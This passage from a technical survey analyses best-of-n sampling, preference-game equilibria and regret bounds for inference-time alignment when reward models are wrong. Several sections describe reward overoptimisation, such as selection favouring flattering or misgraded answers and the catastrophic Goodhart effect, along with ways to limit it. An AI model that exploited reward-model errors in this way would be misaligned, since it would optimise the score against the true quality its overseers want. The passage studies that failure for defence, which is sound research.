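Hosseini and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. They construct an example with K equally likely responses. Under P̂, the first response beats every other with probability ½ + δ, and the others tie among themselves. Two possible worlds are consistent with this model. In one, the first response beats the second with probability ½ + 3δ, and in the other, the second beats the first with probability ½ + δ. All other preferences match P̂. Because P̂ is the same in both worlds, a method must return the first response with the same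 probability p in both. Its gap is at least 2(1 − p)δ in one world and 2pδ in the other, so even the best choice, p = ½, leaves a gap of at least δ. Since P̂ is wrong on a single pair, δ equals ε · C_uni/(2√2).

For K = 10 and ε = 0.01, δ is 0.035. The lower bound depends on ε and C_uni in the same way as the upper bound, but the upper bound of 0.3 is 8.5 times as large. The lower bound holds only for ε up to √2/(3K), which is 0.047 here.

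The problem is hard because a general preference model allows any pair of responses to be an exception. Cycles aren't the cause, since neither world in this construction contains a strict one. Bradley-Terry scores would rule out both worlds, because two responses that tie must have the same score and so the same chance of beating the first response. Hosseini and colleagues note that the best guarantees for scalar rewards depend on the square root of the coverage of one comparison policy, rather than on the coverage of all policies.

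The time needed to solve the linear program grows as n^3.5. Nash Mirror Descent, the paper's faster alternative, starts with equal weights on the n candidates and improves them over repeated rounds. Each round computes every candidate's win rate r against the current mixture and multiplies the candidate's weight in a running base mixture by exp(r/2). Multiplying the updated base weights by the same factor again gives the mixture for the next round, with the current win rates serving as a prediction of the next ones. The method returns the average of the mixtures over all rounds. After (2 · log n + ½)/(ε · C_uni) rounds, its duality gap is at most 5ε · C_uni. In the example with ten responses, 113 rounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.5, so no response beats the returned mixture more than 75% of the time.

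Both methods need P̂ for every pair of candidates. For n = 64 that is 2,016 comparisons, whereas best-of-n needs 64 scores.

### Why the guarantee is empty for open-ended text

C_uni depends on the least likely response, even if that response is gibberish. If the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of one half, which is a generous assumption, the whole answer has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and C_uni is at least 1.3 × 10³⁰. With ε = 0.01, the theorem requires about 3 × 10³¹ draws. More draws wouldn't help, because a duality gap can't exceed 1 and the bound is below 1 only if ε is smaller than 3 × 10⁻³¹.

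With 64 draws and ε = 0.01, the condition on n requires C_uni to be at most 3.02, so the theorem covers only prompts with at most three possible responses. It could apply to a multiple-choice question or a yes-or-no judgement, but not to a summary or an essay. The lower bound doesn't show that the method fails on summaries or essays either, because it describes worst-case preferences.

A weaker guarantee does survive. Suppose that the opponent must choose from the same n candidates. P̂ gives such an opponent a win rate of at most one half. A sample contains n(n − 1) ordered pairs of candidates, each with a mean squared error of ε², and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the opponent's true win rate is on average at most

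½ + ε · √(n(n − 1)).

The bound doesn't depend on how many responses are possible. With n = 8 and ε = 0.01, the opponent wins at most 57.5% of the time. With n = 64, the bound exceeds 1, because a larger sample makes it more likely that the equilibrium depends on a pair that P̂ has misjudged.

### Whose preferences an equilibrium reflects

If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, that response is the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium always returns it, so the other 49% never get the response they prefer. When there is no Condorcet winner and no pair ties, Liu, Long and colleagues show that the equilibrium must mix at least three responses. They present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences without adding a separate term for diversity.

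Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that such mixing falls well short of proportional representation. They replace the payoff P(y ≻ y′) with Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) for an arbitrary function Ψ and ask which properties of the equilibrium survive. One goal is preference matching, where the policy reproduces a target distribution that reflects the diversity of people's preferences. They prove that no smooth, learnable Ψ can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches such a target, even if the Bradley-Terry model holds. In the uneven cycle above, for example, Z gets two thirds of the probability because of its position in the cycle, although X wins more comparisons overall.

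In practice, best-of-n and Best-of-Nash still vary their answers because they draw new candidates each time. That variety comes from the reference policy, and there is no reason to expect it to match the spread of opinion among people. A single answer is fine for an arithmetic question, but failing to reflect that spread can be a serious defect when a prompt asks for a political opinion.

The same analysis shows that the equilibrium returns the Condorcet winner, whenever one exists, if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(½) for t above one half and less than Ψ(½) for t below it. If we view a learned preference model as a distorted version of the true preferences, it can get every margin wrong and still lead to the Condorcet winner, as long as it gets the direction of each majority right. This condition allows much more error than a bound in terms of ε · C_uni, which has to account for an error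 that reverses a close comparison.

If there is no Condorcet winner, it is natural to require that the equilibrium stay within the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside it. Shi and colleagues show that, for continuous Ψ, this also requires the two orders of a comparison to be consistent, with P̂(y ≻ y′) + P̂(y′ ≻ y) = 1. Several preference models in use don't satisfy this. Best-of-Nash enforces it by comparing each pair only once, but this doesn't remove any bias towards the response shown first.

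### Which selection rule follows

The equilibrium of the game on n candidates is a single response when one candidate beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), and a lottery when none does. A developer can find out which case applies without solving the linear program. A Condorcet winner would survive a knockout tournament, which takes n − 1 comparisons. Comparing the survivor with the candidates it hasn't yet been matched against then shows whether it beats them all. For n = 64, the tournament and the check together take at most 125 comparisons. If the survivor fails the check, the equilibrium is a lottery, and the developer needs the remaining comparisons to compute its probabilities.

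Best-of-n is the special case in which a single score determines every majority preference, so a Condorcet winner always exists and is the candidate with the highest score. Without such a score, best-of-n can still return the Condorcet winner, but only if the reward model happens to rank it first. If the top candidates form a cycle, no deterministic choice is an equilibrium, and selecting by score needs a justification other than the game.

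## Guarantees on true reward when the reward model is wrong

The optimality results and the game discussed so far concern the learned score r̂ or a preference model, not the true reward r*. Whether a higher score means a better answer depends on the errors r̂ − r* among the responses most likely to be selected.

### Independent Gaussian errors

Suppose each response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error are both Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The best of 16 standard Gaussian draws averages 1.77, so the top score among 16 responses averages 1.77 × √2, or about 2.50. Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of any score. The selected response therefore has an expected true quality of about 1.25.

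The score overstates the improvement by a factor of two, but true reward does keep rising as n grows. Because of the noise, sixteen draws with this reward model do about as well as six with a perfect one.

This result requires the errors to be unrelated to quality. If the reward model overrates answers with a feature that makes them worse, such as flattery, its errors are negatively correlated with quality. If the errors also vary more than quality does, this correlation can be strong enough that high scores predict low quality, and then even best-of-2 does worse than a single draw.

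### Rare but very large errors

Suppose the reward model scores 99.9% of responses perfectly. On the remaining 0.1%, chosen regardless of quality, a grading failure adds 10/√U points to the score, where U is uniform between 0 and 1. Every failure adds at least 10 points, and one in a hundred adds more than 100. The errors are heavy-tailed, meaning very large ones are far more common than under a Gaussian distribution.

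| n | True quality, Gaussian errors | True quality, rare failures |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.1 |

For small n the second reward model is better, because the candidates seldom include a failure. With 1,000 draws there is a 63% chance that they include at least one, and when they do, a failure is almost always selected. Quality peaks somewhere above 100 draws and then falls back towards zero, the average of the reference policy. A developer who tested both reward models on a few hundred responses would probably prefer the second, which fails at large n.

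A penalty on KL divergence doesn't solve this problem. A policy can move one hundred-thousandth of its probability onto failures that add more than 100 million points. This raises its average score by at least 1,000, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.0003 nats and its true quality doesn't change. Kwa and colleagues (2024) call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. In this example exp(r̂/β) has an infinite average for every β, so the tilted policy doesn't exist. Best-of-n works better at moderate n, since it can make failures at most n times as common as they are under the reference policy.

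### Squared error and coverage

Real reward models don't come with a known error distribution. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, therefore assume only that the error is small on average. Their framework has three parts:

- Both r* and r̂ lie between 0 and a known maximum, taken as 1 here.
- The error ε is the root-mean-square difference between r̂ and r* on responses from the reference policy.
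- Regret is the expected true reward of a comparison policy π* minus that of the method. The comparison policy can be any policy, and the bounds depend on its coverage coefficient C.

The bounds have to include coverage because the reward model's average error can be small even when its error on rare responses is large. Suppose there are 100 equally likely responses and the reward model gives them all the same score, but one is really 0.1 better than the rest. Then ε is 0.01, and the policy that always returns the better response has a coverage coefficient of 100. The scores don't distinguish this response from the others, so for any method, the better response could be one that the method returns at most 1% of the time. In that case the regret is at least 0.099, however many responses the method draws.

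Huang and colleagues prove more generally that every method has a regret of at least ¼·√C·ε in some case. Their proof allows negative true rewards, which the framework rules out, but the example above stays within the allowed range. So no method can guarantee a regret better than proportional to √C·ε.

### Why best-of-n does well up to a point

The upper bound for best-of-n compares it with an imaginary procedure. That procedure looks at the same n draws and picks one by approximate rejection sampling, with the aim of imitating π*. It can't run in practice, because nobody knows π*, but it makes the proof work in three parts:

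1. **Enough draws can imitate π\*.** With a cap of M on the density ratio, the imitation differs from π* in total variation by at most E_M + exp(−(n/M)(1 − E_M)), where E_M is the E_M-divergence between π* and the reference policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the loss in true reward is no larger than this.
2. **Best-of-n has the higher learned score.** Both procedures choose from the same draws, and best-of-n takes the top score, so no other choice can beat it on r̂.
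3. **The learned score is not too far from the truth.** By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy's average error is at most ε times the square root of its coverage coefficient. The density ratio of best-of-n never exceeds n, so its average error is at most √n·ε. For the imitation, the same reasoning gives at most (2√C + ½)·ε.

Adding these up gives, whenever E_M is at most one half,

regret ≤ E_M + exp(−(n/M)(1 − E_M)) + (2√C + ½)·ε + √n·ε.

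M appears only in the proof, so one can choose whichever value makes the bound smallest. Since E_M is at most C/M, a good choice leads to the main theorem. Up to a constant factor, and for n large enough relative to C,

regret ≲ C·log(1/ε)/n + √n·ε.

The first term falls with n because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second grows because selection puts more weight on responses that the reward model may have misjudged. The best n is proportional to (C·log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3), and the regret is then proportional to (C·ε²·log(1/ε))^(1/3). Ignoring logarithms, this regret bound shrinks like ε^(2/3), whereas the lower bound for all methods shrinks like ε.

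The second term is slightly loose. Without ties, the coverage coefficient of best-of-n is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, which would reduce that term by almost 30%.

Squared error also counts mistakes that don't change which response is selected. A reward model that adds 0.3 to every true reward has an error of 0.3 but selects the same responses as the true reward would. Since best-of-n depends only on the ranking, the bound holds for any increasing transformation of the scores that stays within the range. We can therefore use the transformation with the smallest error.

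### Coverage 100 and error 0.01

With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the explicit bound is smallest at about 1,800 draws, where it guarantees a regret of at most 0.88. Regret can't exceed 1, so this guarantee is weak, even though the reward model is typically off by only one hundredth of the scale. If 0.01 were the mean squared error, ε would be 0.1 and the bound would be uninformative.

Reducing ε tenfold, to 0.001, lowers the bound roughly fivefold, to about 0.18, as expected from the exponent of 2/3.

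The guarantee is better when the density ratio of π* is never much larger than its average. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and let π* be the reference policy restricted to right answers. If 1% of reference answers are right, every right answer has a density ratio of 100. Setting M = 100 makes E_M zero, and the bound drops to 0.42 at about 360 draws. In general, Huang and colleagues show that the tuned regret is proportional to √(C_∞·log(1/ε))·ε, where C_∞ is the largest density ratio of π*. For right-or-wrong tasks, C_∞ equals C, so best-of-n matches the limit for all methods up to a logarithmic factor.

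Bounds like these can be far from what happens in a given case. Consider a prompt with three possible answers, which Huang and colleagues use in one of their lower bounds:

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1% | 1 | 0.93 |
| Flawed | 0.005% | 0 | 1 |
| Useless | the rest | 0 | 0 |

The error ε is again 0.01 and the coverage of the correct answer is 100. Best-of-n returns the flawed answer whenever it is among the draws, and the correct one if it appears without the flawed one. Its regret against always answering correctly is:

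| n | Regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 |

Best-of-n is excellent here with about 500 draws, but with 100,000 it is no better than a single draw. A developer couldn't easily predict this, because even after labelling 1,000 reference answers to check the reward model, they would have a 95% chance of never seeing the flawed answer.

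### What tuning n cannot fix

The same construction works for every n. If the flawed answer has a reference probability of 1/(2n), it appears among the n draws at least 39% of the time. As long as √n·ε is at most 1, a suitable choice of rewards then makes the regret at least 0.39·√n·ε, so regret can actually grow with n, as the upper bound allows.

The theorem that best-of-n can't do better than ε^(2/3) needs a comparison policy that is hard to imitate. Huang and colleagues number the responses from 1 and give response i a reference probability of 3/4^i. The comparison policy gives it a probability of 1/2^i up to some cutoff and a constant density ratio after that. Up to the cutoff, each step halves the comparison policy's probability and doubles its density ratio. With a cutoff of 20, the coverage coefficient is only 7.7, but the largest density ratio is just over a million.

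With n draws, no method can reproduce the part of the comparison policy whose density ratio is well above n, which holds roughly 1/n of that policy's probability. If the valuable responses are there, every method loses about 1/n in true reward. In a different case, reward-model errors on the selected responses can make best-of-n lose √n·ε. The two losses are equal, at about ε^(2/3), when n is about ε^(−2/3).

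For each n, the theorem gives a case where that n does badly, so no rule that sets n from C and ε alone can guarantee regret proportional to ε. Some n may still work well for each particular prompt, as 500 draws did above, but finding it would require true rewards for the prompt or other information about where the reward model is wrong.

### InferenceTimePessimism

In best-of-n, n controls both how many responses the system can look at and how strongly it trusts the reward model. InferenceTimePessimism, the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, uses n only for the first purpose and a separate parameter β for the second. It aims at the policy that maximises

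E[r̂(y)] − (β/2)·(C_π − 1),

where C_π is the coverage coefficient of the policy π, so that C_π − 1 is its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. The solution has a density ratio of

w(y) = max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β),

with λ set so that the probabilities add up to one. In the example with responses A, B and C and scores of 0, 1 and 2, β = 1 gives λ = −0.3 and density ratios of 0.3, 1.3 and 2.3. The policy returns C 46% of the time, compared with 53% for the tilted policy at the same β. The density ratio rises in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially, so one absurdly high score has less influence.

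The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average of w over these responses is 1. Sorting the scores makes this quick.
3. Draw up to n new responses, one at a time, and accept each with probability w(y)/M, where M = (1 − λ)/β is the largest density ratio that any score could produce. Return the first response accepted.
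4. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the reference policy.

Because scores are never negative, λ is at least −β and M is at most 1 + 1/β. With β = 0.1, step 3 takes at most 11 draws on average, while exact rejection sampling for the tilted policy at the same β can take about 22,000.

The chi-squared penalty suits this problem because it charges for the same quantity that lets errors grow. Write π_β for the target policy and C_β for its coverage coefficient. Its regret splits into three parts:

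- The reward model may undervalue π*, by at most √C·ε.
- On the learned score, π* can beat π_β by at most (β/2)·(C − C_β), because π_β maximises the penalised objective.
- The reward model may overvalue π_β, by at most √C_β·ε, which is never more than (β/2)·C_β + ε²/(2β).

When these are added, the terms in C_β cancel. What remains is

regret ≤ √C·ε + (β/2)·C + ε²/(2β).

Setting β = ε/√C makes this bound 2√C·ε, which matches the limit for all methods up to a constant. For C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the target policy's regret is at most 0.2, while the bound for best-of-n is 0.88.

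This bound doesn't contain n, because the target policy is the same however many responses the system draws. Extra draws only make the estimate of λ more accurate and reduce the chance that the algorithm accepts none of them. Huang and colleagues prove that the full algorithm has the same guarantee, up to a constant factor, once n exceeds a constant times (1/β)·log(1/(β·ε²)). They call this property scaling-monotonic. Performance can still fall as n grows if a smaller n happened to beat the bound, but it won't fall below the bound.

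In the case with the flawed answer, β = 0.001 gives the correct answer a density ratio of 99 and the flawed one a ratio of 170. The flawed answer then makes up 0.85% of the output, so the regret is 0.0085 for any sufficiently large n, while best-of-n's regret never falls below 0.03.

The method's recommended β depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know. If β is too small, the problem returns, and at β = 0.00001 the flawed answer's share rises to 36%. Setting β too high makes poor use of a good reward model, especially one that already undervalues good answers. The method also needs scores on a meaningful scale, which best-of-n does not.

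It also needs more draws. At β = 0.001, step 3 alone can take about 4,600 draws to have a 99% chance of accepting one. Part of this increase is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues show that any method using n draws can have a regret of about 1/n even when coverage is good, so a regret proportional to ε takes at least about 1/ε draws.

### The regret of soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random with weights exp(r̂/λ), also separates the number of draws from the trust in the reward model. Here λ is its temperature again. Aminian and colleagues (2025) analyse its regret, and the three-way split used above gives a simple bound. As n grows, the output approaches the tilted policy, for which

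regret ≤ √C·ε + λ·KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + cosh(1/(2λ))·ε.

The middle term comes from the tilted policy's own objective. The last term uses the bound cosh(1/(2λ)) on the square root of the tilted policy's coverage coefficient, which holds when scores are between 0 and 1. Like the bound for InferenceTimePessimism, this bound needs no new assumption about the errors and stays finite as n grows, whereas the bound for ordinary best-of-n diverges.

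However, cosh(1/(2λ)) grows exponentially as λ falls, so the possible error outgrows the penalty. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, KL(π* ‖ π_ref) can be as large as log 100. The best temperature is then about 0.14, and the bound is 0.92. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that no β lets the tilted policy match the √C·ε limit in general, so a better derivation wouldn't eliminate the gap entirely.

A well-chosen temperature can still be good enough on a particular prompt. In the example with the flawed answer, soft best-of-n with λ = 0.1 has a regret of about 0.02 for large n, but with λ = 0.01 it returns the flawed answer 85% of the time.

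### Adapting to the distribution of scores

The bounds so far depend on the size of the error and on coverage, but not on how the scores themselves are distributed. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that this distribution should determine how cautious the selection is. They model the gap between a score and its maximum of 1 by

P(1 − r̂ ≤ u) = u^(1/κ).

With κ = 10, 63% of responses score within 0.01 of the maximum, compared with almost none at κ = 0.1. The paper calls the first case heavy-tailed, but here the term refers to scores concentrated near the maximum, not to large errors as in the example of grading failures.

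Their method estimates κ separately for each prompt from the top scores among the candidates. It then weights each candidate by

(1 + (α − 1)·r̂/λ)^(1/(α − 1)), where α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

and draws one at random. The constant κ₀ sets where the method switches from one behaviour to the other. When top scores are rare, α is close to 1 and the weights are nearly exponential, as in soft best-of-n. When they are common, α is close to 2 and the weights are nearly linear in the score. Hsu and colleagues present the linear case as InferenceTimePessimism.

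The theory behind this rule compares an upper bound on regret for the two kinds of weights. The bound is a sampling error plus ε times a distortion factor (the square root of the coverage coefficient), minus the gain in learned score. When top scores are rare, exponential weights gain more because they put more weight on the few good candidates. When top scores are common, the analysis favours linear weights because its distortion factor for exponential weights is 1 + 1/(4λ²κ), which grows rapidly as λ falls.

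The second half of this argument is weak because the expression for the distortion factor is accurate only for large λ. With κ = 10 and λ = 0.05 it gives 11, while the true factor is 1.15. The true factor is small because favouring responses that score near the top barely changes the policy when most responses already do. With enough draws to ignore the sampling error, exponential weights have the better bound in this case unless ε is above about 0.35, which would mean a very poor reward model.

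Hsu and colleagues derive the linear weights from a family of penalties that includes chi-squared divergence, but they treat the normalising constant as a factor that can be divided out. This works for exponential weights, but in a linear weight the constant is a threshold inside the bracket, like λ in InferenceTimePessimism, and changing it changes the policy. In the example with A, B and C, lowering the penalty towards zero should make the policy return C every time, but with the published weights C's share only reaches 57%. The linear rule is therefore much more cautious than InferenceTimePessimism with a small β, and it doesn't inherit that method's guarantee.

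Even without these problems, a smaller upper bound on one method's regret wouldn't prove that the regret itself is smaller. Adapting to each prompt may still be a good idea, but this analysis gives no guarantee that it raises the true reward.

### Feeding good answers back to the model

All the methods above draw their candidates independently. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes reward-filtered sequential best-of-n, which adds every answer that scores above a threshold to the model's input so that later draws can build on it. The procedure returns the highest-scoring of all the answers drawn.

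The analysis assumes that the language model is a mixture of several styles, each with its own distribution over answers, and that it infers the style from the answers already in its input by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that any answer above the threshold is at least e^Δ times as probable under one particular style as under any other. A few accepted answers are then enough to shift the model towards that style, which is the most likely to produce good answers.

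Suppose the best answer has probability 0.1% under the mixture but 2% under the right style, which has a prior weight of 5%. Ordinary best-of-n needs on the order of 1,000 draws to find the answer, and even an ideal sequential method would need about 50. If one draw in 50 passes the threshold and Δ = 3, the theorem of Yu and colleagues gives about 400 draws for their procedure to reach a regret on the order of 0.01. These numbers leave out logarithmic factors, which could change the comparison. The theorem does not guarantee an improvement on easy prompts, because ordinary best-of-n finds a good answer before the filter has collected enough examples.

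One of their corollaries doesn't establish an advantage over ordinary best-of-n when π* always returns the single best answer and the target regret δ is small. It puts the number of draws needed at a constant fraction of C/δ, compared with C/δ for ordinary best-of-n. But in this case ordinary best-of-n needs only about C·log(1/δ) draws, which is fewer than the corollary's figure.

The more serious limitation is that Yu and colleagues measure regret with the same reward they use to select answers. Their theorems therefore assume the reward model is correct, and they acknowledge that the feedback loop can amplify errors when their assumptions fail.

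Feedback also removes best-of-n's limit of n on the density ratio, which the √n·ε term in its bound depends on. Suppose that a style with a prior weight of 1% produces wrong answers that pass the filter, while nothing else passes. The worst of these answers also scores highest, and it makes up 1% of that style's output. Best-of-100 returns it about 1% of the time, in line with the limit. In the sequential procedure, the first wrong answer to pass can pull all later draws into the same style, so the procedure returns the worst answer about 27% of the time.

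## Guarantees on win rate and why the analyses disagree

Huang and colleagues call best-of-n suboptimal because no choice of n matches the best possible guarantee on expected true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach the opposite conclusion. Block co-wrote both papers. The theorems don't contradict each other because the later paper measures success by win rate, and the reward model's error by how often it puts two responses in the wrong order.

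### Counting misordered pairs

In this framework, the response with the higher true reward r* always wins. Regret is the win rate of a comparison policy π* minus the method's win rate, both measured against the reference policy.

The pairwise error ε_pw is the average disagreement between r̂ and r* over the order of two independent draws from the reference policy. The disagreement is 1 if r̂ and r* put the two draws in opposite orders, ½ if exactly one of them has a tie, and 0 otherwise.

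Suppose the reward model swaps B and C in the three-response example. It misorders a pair whenever one draw is B and the other is C, which happens 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 12% of the time. Best-of-4 wins 76.8% of comparisons under the swapped ranking but only 66.9% under the true one.

Neither pairwise error nor squared error bounds the other. Pairwise error, like best-of-n itself, depends only on the ranking, so a reward model that divides every true reward by ten has no pairwise error, though its squared error can be large. Conversely, suppose half of the responses have a true reward of 0.9, the rest are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.105, and the reward model adds or subtracts 0.01 at random. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but its pairwise error is 12.5% because the noise scrambles the order within each half.

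### The bound for best-of-n

The proof has the same three parts as the one for expected reward, but the error term changes from √n·ε to n·ε_pw, because the error on a pair is at most 1 and the density ratio of best-of-n is at most n. The imitation of π*, whose density ratio is capped at M, adds M·ε_pw. The result is

regret ≤ E_M + ½·exp(−n/M) + (M + n)·ε_pw,

where E_M is again the E_M-divergence between π* and the reference policy. Sriraman and Block set M to n/log(1/ε_pw), which makes the exponential term negligible.

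If a comparison policy's density ratio never exceeds 100, E_M is zero at M = 100. For such a policy, if the reward model misorders one pair in 10,000, the bound has a minimum of 0.06 at about 390 draws. With one error in 1,000 pairs, the minimum is 0.36 at about 160 draws. With one error in 100, the bound exceeds 1 for every n and is therefore uninformative.

That last failure can actually occur. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 100 equally likely responses with identical scores, one response is good and the rest are equally bad. The pairwise error is just under 1%, but a method might return the good response at most 1% of the time. It would then win at most half of its comparisons with the reference policy, while a policy that always returns the good response would win 99.5%.

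Sriraman and Block turn this construction into a general lower bound. For any method that only draws samples from the reference policy and scores them, there is a case in which its regret is at least a constant times

the minimum over M of (M·ε_pw + E_M).

The upper bound for a well-chosen n has the same form, apart from a logarithmic factor, and they call best-of-n statistically optimal in this sense.

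They also show that best-of-n needs the fewest draws possible, up to a logarithmic factor. Suppose one answer in M is right and the reward model is perfect. A method can't return a right answer it hasn't drawn, so after n draws its regret against always answering correctly is at least ½·(1 − 1/M)^n. For M = 100, reducing the regret to 0.01 takes at least 390 draws, and in general the number of draws has to grow in proportion to M.

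### A simpler guarantee when scores don't tie

Both lower bounds use cases where most responses tie, and the picture is better without ties. On a learned ranking with no ties, best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1), and the change to the true ranking costs at most n·ε_pw. Therefore

true win rate ≥ n/(n + 1) − n·ε_pw.

The win-rate guarantee doesn't involve a comparison policy or a coverage condition. With a perfect reward model and no ties, 99 draws are enough for a win rate of 0.99, however rare the best responses are. By contrast, in the right-or-wrong example, getting within 0.01 of the best policy takes about 39,000 draws if one answer in 10,000 is right.

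The guaranteed win rate is highest, at (1 − √ε_pw)², when n is about 1/√ε_pw − 1. With an error of 1%, it is 81% at n = 9. With an error of 0.1%, it is nearly 94% at n ≈ 31. The error has to be below 1/12, or about 8.3%, to guarantee that best-of-n beats a single draw at all.

No other method can do much better in the worst case. To win often on the learned ranking, a method has to put most of its probability on a small set of top-scoring responses. If a small part of that set is last in the true ranking, the pairwise error stays small, but the method returns those responses often. Spreading the probability more widely reduces this loss but lowers the win rate on the learned ranking. Even with the best balance between the two, any method can fall short of a perfect win rate by at least a constant times √ε_pw.

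### Sampling from the top 1/M

Best-of-n still degrades when n is too large, because the term n·ε_pw keeps growing. Sriraman and Block's remedy limits how far selection can go:

1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Keep the best n/M of them, rounded up, breaking ties at random.
3. Return one of those at random, each with equal probability.

If n is at most M, step 2 keeps a single response and the procedure is ordinary best-of-n. As n grows, the output approaches the reference policy restricted to the top 1/M of responses. The fixed-threshold rule samples from the same policy when a draw passes with probability 1/M, but it requires the threshold in advance.

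The restricted policy is the solution of an optimisation problem, which is to maximise

E[r̂(y)] − R_max·E_M(π ‖ π_ref),

where R_max is the largest possible score and scores are never negative. Any probability above M times the reference density costs R_max per unit, and no response can earn more than that, so nothing is lost by keeping the density ratio at or below M. Under that cap, the best policy gives the top-scoring responses a ratio of M until it has used up all its probability, which happens after the top 1/M. The quantile of a returned response is then uniform between 1 − 1/M and 1, so its win rate on the learned ranking is 1 − 1/(2M).

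Since the density ratio never exceeds M, the error term stops at M·ε_pw. Without ties, the proof gives

regret ≤ E_M + 2M·ε_pw + 1/(n + 1).

The guarantee depends on n only through its last term, so extra draws can't make it worse. The win rate itself can still fall as n grows. With M = 10, it drops from 0.909 at ten draws to 0.875 at eleven, because the procedure then keeps two candidates instead of one. It rises to 0.929 at 20 draws, so n should be a multiple of M.

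Sriraman and Block state the last term as a constant times 1/n for all scores, but this fails when scores tie. They break ties by giving each draw a random number, but overlook that selection favours high numbers. Suppose that 1% of answers are right, the reward model is perfect, M is 100 and n is 1,000. The procedure keeps ten candidates, but often fewer than ten draws are right, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. This lowers the win rate by 6 percentage points instead of 0.1, and the loss shrinks only in proportion to √(M/n). With a checker that passes or fails answers, sampling from the top 1/M therefore needs many more draws than the theorem implies.

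Whether top-quantile sampling beats best-of-n depends on what limits the selection. If the density ratio may not exceed 10, sampling from the top tenth wins 0.95 of the time on the learned ranking, and best-of-10 wins 0.909. But the top-tenth policy has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.30 nats, which is about the same as best-of-26, and best-of-26 wins 0.963. The guarantees on the true ranking use the density ratio, so they favour the top tenth:

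| Policy | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate, learned ranking | Guaranteed true win rate at ε_pw = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.909 | 0.859 |
| Top tenth | 10 | 2.30 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| Best-of-26 | 26 | 2.30 | 0.963 | 0.833 |

M needs tuning just as n does, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual method where monotonicity isn't needed.

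Both guarantees extend to opponents other than the reference policy. If the opponent is at most L times as likely as the reference policy to give any particular response, the error term is multiplied by L. For a best-of-4 opponent, L is 4. Public evaluations often use a different, stronger model as the opponent, and L is then likely to be enormous because it compares the probabilities of whole answers. L is infinite if the opponent can give an answer that the reference policy never would. The extension therefore gives little assurance about the leaderboard comparisons that motivate it.

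### A case against the chi-squared method

InferenceTimePessimism, which penalises chi-squared divergence, matches the limit for expected reward. Sriraman and Block prove that its target policy can be worse than top-quantile sampling on win rate by any constant factor, even with the best β. An example with three kinds of answer shows how:

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Learned score |
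|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Good | 9.9% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Flawed | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model misorders 0.2% of pairs. Sampling from the top tenth returns the flawed answer 1% of the time, for a regret of 0.0095. The chi-squared method's density ratio rises with the score, and the flawed answer scores ten times as high as the good one. At the best β, the flawed answer makes up 9.2% of the method's output, for a regret of 0.087.

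The example depends on the scale of the scores. If the good answer scored 0.9 instead of 0.1, the ranking and the pairwise error would be the same, but the chi-squared method's regret would fall to about 0.011. The reward model in the table also has a root-mean-square error of 0.55, which is far too large for the chi-squared guarantee to give a useful bound. The result is a good reason not to use that method with badly scaled scores, but it doesn't show that the method is worse when its assumptions hold.

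### Two verdicts side by side

The table omits constants and logarithms. C is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy, and E_M is at most C/(4M), so the win-rate bounds can be written in terms of C.

| | Expected reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model error | root-mean-square error ε | pairwise error ε_pw |
| Error term for best-of-n | √n·ε | n·ε_pw |
| Regret of best-of-n at the best n | (C·ε²)^(1/3) | √(C·ε_pw) |
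| Limit for all methods | √(C·ε²) | √(C·ε_pw) |
| Verdict on best-of-n | suboptimal | optimal up to a logarithm |

When C = 100 and ε² and ε_pw are both 0.0001, best-of-n's entry for expected reward is 0.22, and the limit is 0.10. For win rate, best-of-n's entry and the limit are both 0.10.

Part of the difference comes from how strongly extreme rewards affect each measure of success. Suppose that 99% of responses have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the remaining 1% have a reward of 1. A policy that always returns one of the top 1% has an expected reward of 1 and a win rate of 0.995. Always returning the best of the other responses instead lowers the expected reward by 90%, to 0.1, but lowers the win rate by only half a percentage point, to 0.99. Sriraman and Block note that the earlier lower bounds rely on small sets of valuable responses like this one, which hardly affect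 win rate.

The analyses also differ in how they measure the reward model's error. In a worst case for best-of-n from the squared-error analysis, the reward model makes small numerical mistakes on a set of responses with a total probability of about 1/n. These mistakes barely change the average squared error, but they can put a worse response at the top. Pairwise error counts every reversed comparison in full, however small the numerical mistake. This reward model therefore has a pairwise error of about 1/n, so the win-rate bound gives no guarantee at that n.

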